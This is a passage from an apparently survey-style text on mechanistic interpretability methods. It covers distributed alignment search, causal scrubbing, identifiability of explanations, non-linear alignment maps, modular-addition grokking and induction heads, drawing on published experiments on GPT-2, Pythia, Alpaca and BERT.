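7. After many pairs, measure the IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

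Steps 3 to 5 amount to

h′ = R⁻¹[(1 − P)R h_b + P R h_s]

where P keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero. If the algorithm has several variables, each gets its own set of coordinates.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this kind of research "what-then-where", because the researcher first proposes what the network computes and then searches for where it does so. Without DAS, the search is hard even in small networks, since there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32.

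Step 7 is necessary because the training in step 6 can find a direction that changes the output through a pathway the network does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in feedforward layer 8 of GPT-2 small.

### Are both pairs alike?

Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a task from psychology called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. They trained a three-layer network that answered perfectly on new objects, then compared three algorithms:

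- Compute whether each pair matches, then compare the two results.
- Compute only whether the left pair matches, and leave the rest for the final step.
- Store only the identity of the first object, and leave the rest for the final step.

All three algorithms solve the task, so only interventions can distinguish them. With 16 neurons in the first layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 for the algorithm that computes both matches when each variable had 8 dimensions, and 0.88 when each had one. A search over groups of whole neurons reached at most 0.60, and assigning each learned dimension to its nearest neuron gave 0.73. The left-pair algorithm scored up to 0.99, as expected, because it describes part of the same computation. The algorithm that stores the first object's identity scored at most 0.55, where chance is 0.50.

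Geiger and colleagues report the best of three runs, measured on the training pairs, so these scores are probably somewhat too high. As a check, they also ran DAS on random networks that performed at chance. DAS couldn't raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input, because a large enough random network contains some direction that happens to have the effect the experimenter is looking for.

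They also tested for the ambiguity in the adder, where L might hold x + y or x and y separately. They trained a second rotation within the dimensions for "the left pair matches" to find the first object's identity. It scored no more than 0.51, so the network seems to have stored the comparison and discarded the objects' identities.

The same check gave the opposite result for BERT. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a perfect alignment, with an IIA of 1.00, for a variable that records whether the first word implies the second. But a second rotation within the aligned dimensions found the identity of a single word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. BERT was apparently storing both words at that point for later layers to compare. The perfect score was accurate, but it did not show that BERT had already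 worked out the relation.

### Price tags in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues ran the first test on a large language model in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023). They studied Alpaca, an early instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters, which they told to say yes only if an item's price fell within a given range, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars. They then gave it a price, and Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

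One study compared four algorithms that would each solve the task perfectly. It tested them with a version of distributed alignment search (DAS) that also learns how many dimensions each variable needs. As a baseline, it replaced the trained rotation with a random one.

| Proposed algorithm | Highest IIA | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether the price is above the lower limit, then finish | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
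| Check each limit separately, then combine the results | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Find the midpoint of the range, then measure the price's distance from it | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Store the range as a single value, then compare the price with it | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The algorithms that check limits clearly did better. They are compatible, because a network that checks both limits also checks the lower one. Each variable needed only 5–10% of the dimensions.

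All four algorithms describe a model that makes no mistakes, so Alpaca's errors cap their scores. On 1,000 inputs that Alpaca got wrong, the algorithm that checks both limits still had an IIA of 0.71. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that Alpaca used the same method there and narrowly missed the right answer.

The more convincing evidence comes from changing the task after training the rotation. A rotation trained on the range from 5.49 to 8.49 dollars scored 0.95 on the range from 2.51 to 5.51. Adding irrelevant text before the instruction, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No", left the score at 0.83. In a model of the same size with random weights, the researchers found alignments with an IIA as high as 0.69, but their IIA fell to zero in every transfer test. A high score on the original task alone could therefore arise by chance in a large enough model.

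A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one. Wu and colleagues point out that a rotation can miss variables that the network encodes nonlinearly, and that researchers can test only the algorithms they think of.

### Causal scrubbing

In an interchange intervention, researchers change a variable and check whether the network gives the predicted new answer. They can also change everything that shouldn't matter under the proposed algorithm and check that the answer stays the same. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) turned this second check into a systematic test.

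Take the adder again, with the hypothesis that L holds x + y, another group of neurons K holds z, and no other neurons matter. For the input (1, 2, 3), this hypothesis permits several replacements at once:

- L can take its activations from (2, 1, 8), because 2 + 1 is also 3.
- K can take its activations from (7, 0, 3), because z is also 3.
- All other neurons can take theirs from any random input.

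If the hypothesis is right, the output should still be 6. The procedure starts at the output and works back towards the input, applying the same rule at each step. For example, the activations of L can come from a mixture of inputs, with the part that carries x taken from any input with x = 2 and the part that carries y from any input with y = 1. The researcher repeats this with many random choices and compares the network's average performance with its normal performance.

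Causal scrubbing therefore tests a whole hypothesis at once, including the claim that the remaining neurons don't matter. Redwood Research used it on a small transformer that classifies sequences of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Part of the hypothesis was that two attention heads check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, and a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it has opened.

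The method tests only which inputs a part of the network treats alike, not which value an activation stands for. For example, one hypothesis might be that a neuron is active when two names match, and another that it is active when they differ. Both put the inputs into the same two groups and permit the same replacements, so they get the same score. Redwood Research accepts that the method cannot eliminate every incorrect hypothesis. A vague hypothesis also has an advantage, because it permits fewer replacements. The claim that every detail of the network matters permits none, so it passes perfectly. Redwood Research recommends starting with a broad hypothesis and making it more specific step by step, while checking how well the network still performs.

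### What the algorithm adds to mediation

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues present most of the field's methods, including causal scrubbing, as special cases of one theory. On this view, the methods differ in the simple model that stands in for the network:

- Measuring accuracy uses a chain of two variables, input → output.
- Mediation analysis uses a chain of three, input → component → output.
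- Ablation, including tests of a circuit that remove everything outside it, uses three variables arranged as a collider.
- Activation patching is an interchange intervention. Path patching is a nested one, because it sets a component to a value that it would have had under an earlier intervention.

This gives researchers a common vocabulary, but it doesn't make the methods equally informative. In the three-variable chain, the middle variable is the component's activation, and the analysis doesn't specify what that activation means. Mediation analysis of the adder would show that swapping L changes the output from 6 to 13, an effect of 7, but an effect of 5 or 10 would have shown equally well that L is a mediator. Testing the hypothesis that L holds x + y also shows what L stands for, because the hypothesis predicts 13 for this swap and a specific output for each of the other pairs, and any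 other result would count against it.

Wang and colleagues applied the same reasoning to indirect object identification (IOI). They already knew the S-inhibition heads mattered when they tested whether these heads pass on a name or a position.

Researchers can also use an alignment that passes such tests to answer some counterfactual questions, such as what GPT-2 small would have output if it had not detected that John's name occurs twice. The alignment map shows which activations to change, and running the model on a suitable source sentence provides their new values.

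### Faults that a perfect score can miss

IIA compares only final outputs after swapping variables in the algorithm. To examine what this leaves out, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compared more than thirty ways of scoring high-level descriptions in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. They used ten simulated systems, from a gas to a microprocessor, for which they knew a correct description. In six further experiments, they planted a subtle fault and checked whether each score distinguished the faulty description from the correct one. IIA did so in two of the six.

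The test can miss the effects of parts of the network that have no counterpart in the algorithm. Suppose the adder has a spare neuron that is zero in every ordinary run, and a later layer adds its value to the output. Swapping L never changes this neuron, so the IIA can be 100%. But setting the neuron to 5 would raise the output by 5, while the hypothesis implies that it would have no effect.

Méloux and colleagues propose a different score, the causal abstraction error. It averages the disagreement between network and algorithm over random interventions, some of which change several variables at once or add noise to parts of the network that have no counterpart in the algorithm. The score detected all six faults, but it missed two when the noise was left out.

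The noise can produce activations that no input would cause. In one experiment, the noise made the correct description look worse, which made the faulty one harder to detect. Whether the spare neuron counts against the hypothesis depends on what the explanation is for. It is irrelevant to predicting the adder's ordinary answers, but someone who plans to edit the network should know about it.

A simpler problem is that random swaps can miss rare errors. If the algorithm is wrong on a fraction p of swaps, the chance that n random swaps all miss the error is (1 − p)ⁿ. A researcher needs 299 swaps for a 95% chance of finding an error that affects 1% of swaps, and 2,995 for one that affects 0.1%. Méloux and colleagues confirmed this pattern on transformers compiled from a known program, where the number of interventions they needed grew in proportion to the rarity of the error, not the size of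 the network.

### Sampling error

Because researchers sample their swaps, every IIA score is an estimate. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, sets out how to attach a margin of error to it. If a researcher fixes the number of swaps, n, in advance, then with probability 1 − δ the true score lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one. For 95% confidence and 1,000 swaps, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. Reducing it to one point takes about 18,400 swaps. This formula is cautious, because it makes no assumption about how much the results vary.

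The guarantee fails if the researcher keeps looking at the results and stops when they seem good. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks them. One type narrows faster when the results vary little, so it needs fewer swaps. In a test on a compressed network that recognises handwritten digits, this type needed 64 swaps to establish a score of at least 0.90, while a more conservative type needed 1,141.

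Choosing the best of many candidates introduces another error, because its score is probably partly luck. A simple correction divides δ by the number of candidates. For a margin of five points, a single planned test needs 738 swaps, but a search over all 144 heads of GPT-2 small needs about 1,730 for each head. The same concern applies to the Alpaca scores, which are the highest across several layers, many positions and three training runs. The transfer tests are a partial safeguard, because the researchers had fixed the rotation before running them.

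A score also depends on which interventions the researcher samples. Asiaee compressed a layer of the digit network from 512 units to 256 and then swapped each remaining unit with a fixed probability. The best compressed version agreed with the original 99% of the time when that probability was 0.1, but 69% of the time when it was 0.5. A score therefore means little unless the researcher states how they chose the swaps.

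Asiaee also measured how much of the IOI answer returns after restoring small groups of heads in a corrupted run. Three name mover heads recovered 96.4% and a group of 13 heads recovered 97.2%, a difference smaller than the combined margins of error. The other ten heads may still be necessary, because this test favours heads that can write the answer by themselves.

More swaps reduce only the error in estimating a score. Asiaee distinguishes this from the problem of identification, which is whether the score captures the causal structure the researcher cares about. Wu and colleagues had expressed a related reservation about Alpaca, writing that even an IIA of 100% would establish a correct account of the network, but perhaps not the only one.

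## Does the evidence single out one mechanism?

Whether more than one account of a network can achieve a perfect score is a question of identifiability, a term from statistics. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence and assumptions leave only one answer, or one stated class of equivalent answers. Suppose someone knows only that two numbers add up to 10. The sum is identifiable, but the two numbers are not, because they could be 3 and 7 or 4 and 6, and checking the sum again won't show which.

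### Every explanation of a tiny network

Most networks are too large for anyone to list all the explanations that fit them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues therefore trained a network with only two hidden layers of three neurons each. Its task was exclusive-or, which means answering "true" if exactly one of two inputs, p and q, is true. A network could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true:

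(p or q) and not (p and q)

Or it could check for each of the two acceptable cases:

(p and not q) or (q and not p)

Both formulas give the right answer for all four possible inputs, so only the network's internal workings could show which one it uses.

The researchers first looked for circuits by running every possible subset of neurons and connections as a separate network, and found 85 that did the task perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for a logical operation that each neuron could be computing. Often more than one operation fits. For example, a neuron that adds its inputs p and q has a value of 0 when both are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are true. It computes "p or q" if every value above 0.5 counts as "true", but "p and q" if only values above 1.5 count. The rest of the circuit ruled out some of these readings, but an average of 535.8 complete interpretations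 remained for each circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, from two candidate algorithms to the neurons that might carry out their steps. Both algorithms had perfect alignments, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. There were 159 in all, not counting any that a broader alignment already covered. Someone who tested only one of the algorithms would have found perfect support for it.

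This makes 45,702 explanations of one very small network. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same purpose and level of detail but describe different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Some of these conflicts are probably mild. If one neuron merely passes a value on to another, swapping the value at either neuron has the same effect, and an explanation can correctly place the value at either one. Perfect alignments for two different algorithms are harder to reconcile, unless the network computes both.

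### Larger networks and more tasks

The researchers repeated the search on many networks of different sizes, trained on various logical operations. The number of explanations grew very quickly:

| Median number of explanations | 2 neurons per hidden layer | 5 neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
| Starting from algorithms | 8 | 3,700 |

These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. The figures for circuits are also too low because the researchers had to skip any circuit that left out less than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

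Training a network on several operations at once reduced the number of explanations. The researchers had expected this because the network then has less spare capacity for each operation. The effect was clear up to four operations, but adding a fifth and sixth made no significant difference.

The implications for language models are unclear. Language models have far more components than these networks, which should allow more explanations, but they also have to do far more with them. Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in a somewhat larger network, which they trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, each of the 3,209 could continue it, so the whole network has at least that many. The researchers accept that their networks are very different from a large transformer,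 but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why it would.

Additional tests can rule out some candidates. For example, Wang and colleagues rejected a smaller circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) because it was incomplete, even though it was more faithful than the one they chose. Preferring the simplest explanation helps less. In the exclusive-or networks, simplicity did not single out one explanation, and a difference of one neuron seems a poor reason to reject an entirely different account of how a network works.

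### Any algorithm can fit any network

In the exclusive-or experiments, each variable of an algorithm had to correspond to whole neurons. Distributed alignment search is more permissive because it can rotate the activations first. The definition of causal abstraction allows the alignment map, which matches activations to variables, to be any invertible function, not just a rotation.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some restriction on the map, the test is empty. If researchers may use any reversible function, they can align any algorithm for a task perfectly with any network that meets five assumptions:

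1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, for each possible answer, there are some activations that would make the network give that answer.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
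5. The network does the task correctly.

These assumptions are not very demanding. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly meets the second, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail because the final layer of some language models makes a few words impossible to produce, but this seems rare in practice.

The network that adds three numbers shows why the theorem holds. Suppose that it really computes x + y first, and that a researcher wants to "prove" that it computes y + z first. The researcher can construct a map as follows:

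1. Give the activations for each input a new set of coordinates, chosen so that every single coordinate is enough to identify the input. This is possible because the inputs are countable and each has its own activations, while a coordinate can take uncountably many values.
2. Let one of these coordinates stand for y + z. Anyone who knows the coordinate knows the input, and so also knows y + z.
3. Swap this coordinate from the source (4, 6, 9) into the base (1, 2, 3). The result is a mixture that no ordinary input produces. It still shows what the algorithm should now output, which is 1 + (6 + 9) = 16.
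4. Turn the mixture back into activations, so that the network can finish its computation. Because no ordinary input produces this mixture, the researcher is free to decide which activations it becomes, and picks some that make the network output 16.

The researcher can do this for every pair of inputs, so the IIA is 100%, even though the network never computes y + z. In effect, the map is a huge look-up table that contains the right answer for every swap. A rotation can't work this way because it applies one simple rule to all activations, so the researcher can't adjust it for each mixture separately.

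The theorem shows only that such a map exists. It doesn't follow that anyone could learn the map from a limited number of examples, or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

### Perfect scores in untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps. For the flexible maps, they used small neural networks whose computations can be run backwards. They started with the hierarchical equality task, in which a network must decide whether two pairs of objects are both matched or both unmatched. With linear maps, the algorithm that compares each pair separately fitted well in the earlier layers and much worse in the third. With flexible maps, it fitted almost perfectly in every layer, so the apparent location of the comparison results depended on the kind of map used. The most flexible maps also achieved an IIA of over 80% in networks with random weights.

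They then studied IOI in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has a single internal variable, which records whether the person giving the drink is the first or second of the two people named, and it outputs the other name. Only the two largest models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned to do the task. Yet with a flexible map, the algorithm aligned perfectly with models of every size before any training.

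These untrained models can't do the task, so they don't meet the theorem's fifth assumption, and the problem evidently extends beyond the cases the theorem covers. Memorising examples also can't alone explain the high scores, because the researchers measured them on sentences they had not used to train the map.

In the 410-million-parameter model, the results depended on how flexible the map was. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score later in training. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

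Researchers had the same problem earlier with powerful probes, which can learn a task themselves. A flexible alignment map can likewise perform much of the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, but a map that is too simple may miss variables the network uses. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to choose the right amount of flexibility.

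### Are linear maps the answer?

An obvious and reasonable solution is to allow only linear maps, as most researchers already do. The theorem then no longer applies, and in the Pythia experiment the linear maps were the ones that distinguished a model that could do the task from one that could not. There is also some reason to think networks use linear encodings, because later layers can easily read information in that form.

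But the restriction is an assumption about how networks encode information, so an analysis that relies on it can't also confirm it. Sutter and colleagues say the Pythia results incline them towards linear encoding, but that they can't justify this formally. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may be learning part of the task.

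Some networks use non-linear encodings. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe small recurrent networks (which read a sequence one item at a time) that had learned to repeat lists of symbols. In these networks, a vector's direction encodes the symbol, and its size encodes the symbol's position in the list. When the same symbol occurs twice, the vectors for both occurrences lie along the same line, so no linear map can separate them. Geiger and colleagues knew of no large pretrained language model encoding a causal variable non-linearly, but researchers have mostly searched with linear methods, which would have missed such cases.

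Restricting the map to linear functions prevents researchers from aligning any algorithm with any network, but several algorithms may still fit. The exclusive-or experiments used an even stricter rule, requiring each variable to correspond to whole neurons, and still found 159 perfect alignments. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case whether to assume linearity, depending on whether there is independent reason to expect a linear encoding.

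### Testing the map on new inputs

Another way to detect a map that computes the variable itself, instead of finding it in the network, is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to train it. Sutter and colleagues did this for IOI by training the map on one set of names and testing it on a completely different set. This time the IIA was low. If the map had found a variable for "the giver is the first person named", new names should not have mattered. Similarly, in the Alpaca experiments, alignments found in a model with random weights failed every transfer test.

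Geiger and colleagues make generalisation central to their account of computational explanation. They hold that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system, after redescribing the system using some permitted class of maps. Philosophers have long worried that definitions like this are too easy to satisfy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object implements almost any program. David Chalmers replied that the object must also have parts whose causal relations match those of the program, which would rule out most objects. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues strengthens the original worry because its alignments also satisfy causal requirements.

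Geiger and colleagues accept most of this conclusion. They would say that a network implements an algorithm even if the only map between them is very complicated, because such a map still lets a researcher control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts. That control meets the standard of an interventionist theory of explanation. In their view, people who object that the network doesn't "really" use the algorithm are actually objecting that the explanation is bad.

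It is bad because we almost always want to explain more than the cases we have already examined. Suppose a child sees two shapes and two faces, and can tell whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both don't. If the child does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, we can predict that the child will also succeed with arrows pointing up or down. A map that works like a look-up table for shapes and faces doesn't let us predict this. Geiger and colleagues cite research by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how a language model would behave on variants of a task. In the price-range task, a variant might give the price in Turkish lira.

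Geiger and colleagues also suggest that the maps in the theorem are very hard to find, and that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. The evidence only partly supports this. In the hierarchical equality task, no map scored much above 50% for the algorithm that stores the first object's identity, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were not flexible enough. But they easily learned near-perfect maps for IOI.

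Testing whether maps generalise to new inputs can rule out many bad ones, but it can't always single out one explanation. Exclusive-or has only four inputs, apart from noise, so there are almost no new inputs on which to compare 45,702 explanations. In larger tasks, the result depends on how different the new inputs are. The flexible maps for IOI worked on new sentences with familiar names and failed only when the names were also new.

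### Accepting a class of explanations

Perhaps researchers should not expect a single explanation. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different basic quantities but make identical predictions. They don't usually feel obliged to decide which theory is true. If several explanations of a network are equivalent in some clear sense, it may be enough to identify the equivalent explanations without choosing one.

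Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They use this idea to test whether two models solve a task in the same way, without having to describe what that way is. The procedure for models A and B is roughly as follows:

1. Make a variant of A by altering components that don't belong to A's circuit for the task. This should leave its algorithm unchanged.
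2. Check whether A's activations are more similar to the variant's than to B's. Two sets of activations are similar if a linear transformation can turn each into a good approximation of the other.
3. Do the same with a variant of B, comparing B with its own variant and with A.
4. Repeat this n times, and let s be the number of comparisons, out of 2n, in which a model was at least as similar to its own variant as to the other model.

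The score, which they call congruity, is

1 − |s/n − 1|

If A and B use the same algorithm, each model should resemble its own variant more closely only about half the time, so s is about n and the score is near 1. If each model always resembles its own variant more closely, s is 2n and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known answers, which was to judge whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and built 100 transformers for each. Models with the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between models with different sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting models.

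For IOI, average congruity was 0.73 among Pythia models of different sizes, 0.92 among GPT-2 models, and 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one throughout the Pythia family. If the result is reliable, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply the explanation to one many times larger. In two unexplained cases, a Pythia model was unusually similar to a GPT-2 model.

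The method only partly avoids the original problem. To make variants of a language model, Sun and Toneva had to know which components lie outside its circuit, and a different choice of circuit might give different variants. They also measure similarity with linear transformations. Their definition needs some limit on the permitted alignment maps, and they cite Sutter and colleagues to show that it becomes uninformative without one. Knowing that two models share an algorithm also doesn't settle which of the candidate algorithms it is.

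How much the remaining explanations may differ depends on their intended use. Joshi and colleagues give three examples. For a simple yes-or-no classifier, researchers need to know a network's variables only up to a reversible linear transformation and a shift, because these don't affect whether a flat boundary can separate the two classes. To steer a model towards a concept, they may need to know only which group of dimensions carries it. To edit a single piece of knowledge, they need to identify the individual variable.

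### Is it enough to predict and control the network?

A pragmatist might accept having 45,702 explanations of a network, as long as the chosen one is useful. Any of them can be used to predict the answer to an exclusive-or question. Méloux and colleagues think this attitude also resolves much of the dispute over "interpretability illusions". Makelov and colleagues wanted to know whether a direction was part of the network's normal mechanism. Wu and colleagues could reply that a direction which allows prediction and control is useful whether or not it is part of that mechanism.

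However, explanations that predict behaviour equally well may not be equally useful for controlling it. Suppose two circuits can each produce a dangerous behaviour, and a researcher finds one of them. That circuit predicts the behaviour perfectly, but removing it may leave the other intact. The researcher needs to know whether alternatives exist, even if it doesn't matter which is the "true" mechanism. The pragmatic answer therefore works best when the researcher has already tested the intended use directly.

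### Stating what a result assumes

Joshi and colleagues propose a remedy from causal inference. Researchers should state the exact quantity they are estimating, the interventions they allow, and the class of explanations that their evidence can't tell apart. For the experiment in which Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of four heads in GPT-2 small, such a statement might read:

- **Quantity:** the average change in the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".
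- **Interventions:** replacing the outputs of all four heads at once with their outputs on sentences in which Mary does the giving.
- **Remaining explanations:** any account in which these heads pass on information about the giver, whether that is a name, a position or both.

Wang and colleagues later changed the name and the position separately and found that position mattered more. In these terms, allowing a new kind of intervention reduced the number of remaining explanations. Joshi and colleagues compare this to telling a magnetised iron filing from an unmagnetised one, which you can do with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them.

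The statement also makes it harder to confuse existence with uniqueness. A successful circuit search shows that some set of components can produce the behaviour. To call this set "the mechanism", a researcher must also show that every other successful set is equivalent to it. Moving from correlations to interventions on Pearl's ladder isn't enough to show this, because 85 circuits can all pass the same intervention test. The researcher needs either new kinds of intervention or further assumptions to establish uniqueness.

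Assumptions can sometimes guarantee a unique answer. An autoencoder trained only to reconstruct activations could mix its features in countless ways without making its reconstructions worse. Joshi and colleagues describe a version that instead learns from pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. If the concepts vary independently enough across the pairs, the autoencoder provably recovers them, except for their order and scale. It can't separate sentiment from topic, for example, if the two always change together. A researcher can check the data for this before trusting the result. But the proof covers only which features the autoencoder recovers, and showing that the model uses them requires an intervention.

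Lin and Liu want every paper that makes a causal claim about a network to follow a similar rule. The abstract should say that the claim is causal. The paper should then explain what is supposed to make the cause identifiable, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and say how the conclusions would change if they were false. Some of the assumptions they list are already in doubt:

| Method | Assumption | Reason for doubt |
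|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway | Patching a trained direction in GPT-2 small did so |
| Sparse autoencoders | The features are the network's own basic units | About a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one |
| Causal abstraction | The search finds real alignments | Flexible maps found near-perfect alignments in untrained models |
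| Probing with removal | The removal deletes everything about the property | Common methods delete only what a linear probe can find |

Lin and Liu summarise the problem as "Validation is not identification." High faithfulness, for example, shows that a circuit reproduces the network's behaviour, but other circuits might reproduce it too. Lin and Liu take their rule from econometrics, where researchers are expected to say what justifies a causal conclusion. Economists still argue about causes, but their readers know which assumptions to question.

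To find out how common such statements are, Lin and Liu examined 30 papers on mechanistic interpretability and reported that none had a section on identification assumptions. But the two people who classified the papers saw only the title, abstract, research area, venue and year, so they could have missed such a section. The result therefore shows only that these assumptions weren't stated in the abstracts, where few readers would expect to find them.

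Lin and Liu's smaller audit did include the main text, and it also found no such section. They judged that eight of the ten papers at least partly treated a measure such as faithfulness as if it established a cause. The other two were written mainly to criticise existing methods. But a single person made these judgements.

The judgements are also hard to make consistently. In the larger audit, the two coders agreed in only 57% of cases on whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. After correction for chance, their agreement was 0.26, where 0 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu see this as further evidence that papers state their assumptions unclearly. It could equally mean that the coders' instructions were unclear, or that an abstract is too short to show what a paper assumes.

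## Which behaviours have been explained by their mechanisms, and how fully?

Researchers come closest to a full explanation when a network is small, does only one thing, and has few enough possible inputs to test them all. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied such a network, a one-layer transformer they trained to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, much as 10 o'clock plus five hours gives 3 o'clock. The task has only 12,769 possible inputs.

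The network trained on 30% of the sums and soon memorised them, but it got most of the rest wrong. Its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

### Adding numbers on a circle

The network adds numbers by turning them into angles. It places the numbers on five circles. On each circle, moving from one number to the next means turning by a fixed angle, w = 2πk/113, and k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 depending on the circle. For 100 + 50 on the circle with k = 14, where each step is about 44.6 degrees, the calculation runs as follows:

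1. The embedding matrix, which turns each token into a vector, supplies the sine and cosine of each number's angle. Ignoring complete turns, 100 is at 140.2° and 50 is at 70.1°.
2. The attention heads and the feedforward layer combine these values according to two standard identities:
 cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
 sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
 Here they give −0.864 and −0.504, which is the point at 210.3°.
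3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)). This is 1 if c is at the same point as the sum, and less if it is elsewhere. The number 37 is also at 210.3°, so it scores 1.
4. The network adds up each answer's scores from the five circles.

One circle would not be enough to separate the correct answer, 37, from every wrong one. With k = 14, eight steps make almost a complete turn, so the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998, while 37 scores 1. With k = 35, 45 is nearly opposite 37 and scores −0.990. If all five circles count equally, 37 scores 5 in total and 45 only about 1.4.

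Nanda and colleagues first noticed this algorithm because the network's weights and activations rise and fall in regular waves as the input numbers change. They then altered the network and measured its error as a loss, which would be about 4.7 for random guessing.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 feedforward neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines | 0.00000025 |
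| Keep only the ten directions in the feedforward activations that carry the sines and cosines of the sum | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |
| Keep only the five circles' waves in the output scores | 0.00000007 |

Removing any one of the five waves from the output scores also raised the loss considerably, while removing other waves did not raise it. The tests on the feedforward layer are stronger evidence, because a different internal calculation might produce similar waves in the output. In that layer, the ten directions are necessary and sufficient for the right answer.

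Knowing the mechanism also let Nanda and colleagues track learning that accuracy did not show. They removed the five waves at different stages of training to measure how much the network relied on them. Its reliance grew steadily between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on new sums hardly changed. Accuracy jumped later, as the network lost what it had memorised.

The other 79 neurons did not fit the simple formulas as well, and the account does not explain why training produced these five circles. Several of the simplified versions had a lower loss than the real network, so they describe a slightly cleaner calculation than the one it performs. But for this network, researchers know what the main parts compute, how they fit together and how well the account works on every possible input.

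### Other networks, other algorithms

A full explanation of one network may not apply to another that does the same task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) cites a finding that networks without attention can learn modular addition by algorithms that do not use these identities. This differs from non-uniqueness, where several explanations fit the same network, because these networks work differently.

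*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) studied networks trained on group operations, which include modular addition. The networks used a common family of algorithms, but they differed in the particular circuits they learned and the order in which they learned them. Researchers can therefore use a known explanation as a hypothesis about a new network, but they still have to test it.

### Induction heads

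Induction heads continue sequences that have occurred before. Suppose a text contains "red fish" and later "red" again. A model with induction heads can predict "fish" in three steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous token head at "fish" records that the preceding word was "red".
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "red" searches for a position with that record, and attends to "fish".
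3. The induction head copies "fish" to the output and so raises its score.

The later head can find the right place only by using the information the earlier head wrote there. The procedure doesn't depend on what the words mean, so researchers can test it on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of language doesn't help.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) makes the much broader claim that induction heads may be the main source of in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its later predictions. In the models studied, the heads appeared during the same short period of training in which this ability suddenly improved. The paper has strong causal evidence for small attention-only models, but its evidence for larger models with feedforward layers is correlational, so some other change during the same period might have caused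 their improvement. The explanation is fairly complete for copying a repeated sequence, but much less so for in-context learning in general.

A head can also have different roles in different tasks. In the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), induction heads help transmit the position of the repeated name instead of copying the next word. The term "induction head" describes what a head does on repeated text, so researchers have to establish its role in other behaviours separately.

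### Tracing a large model through a replacement

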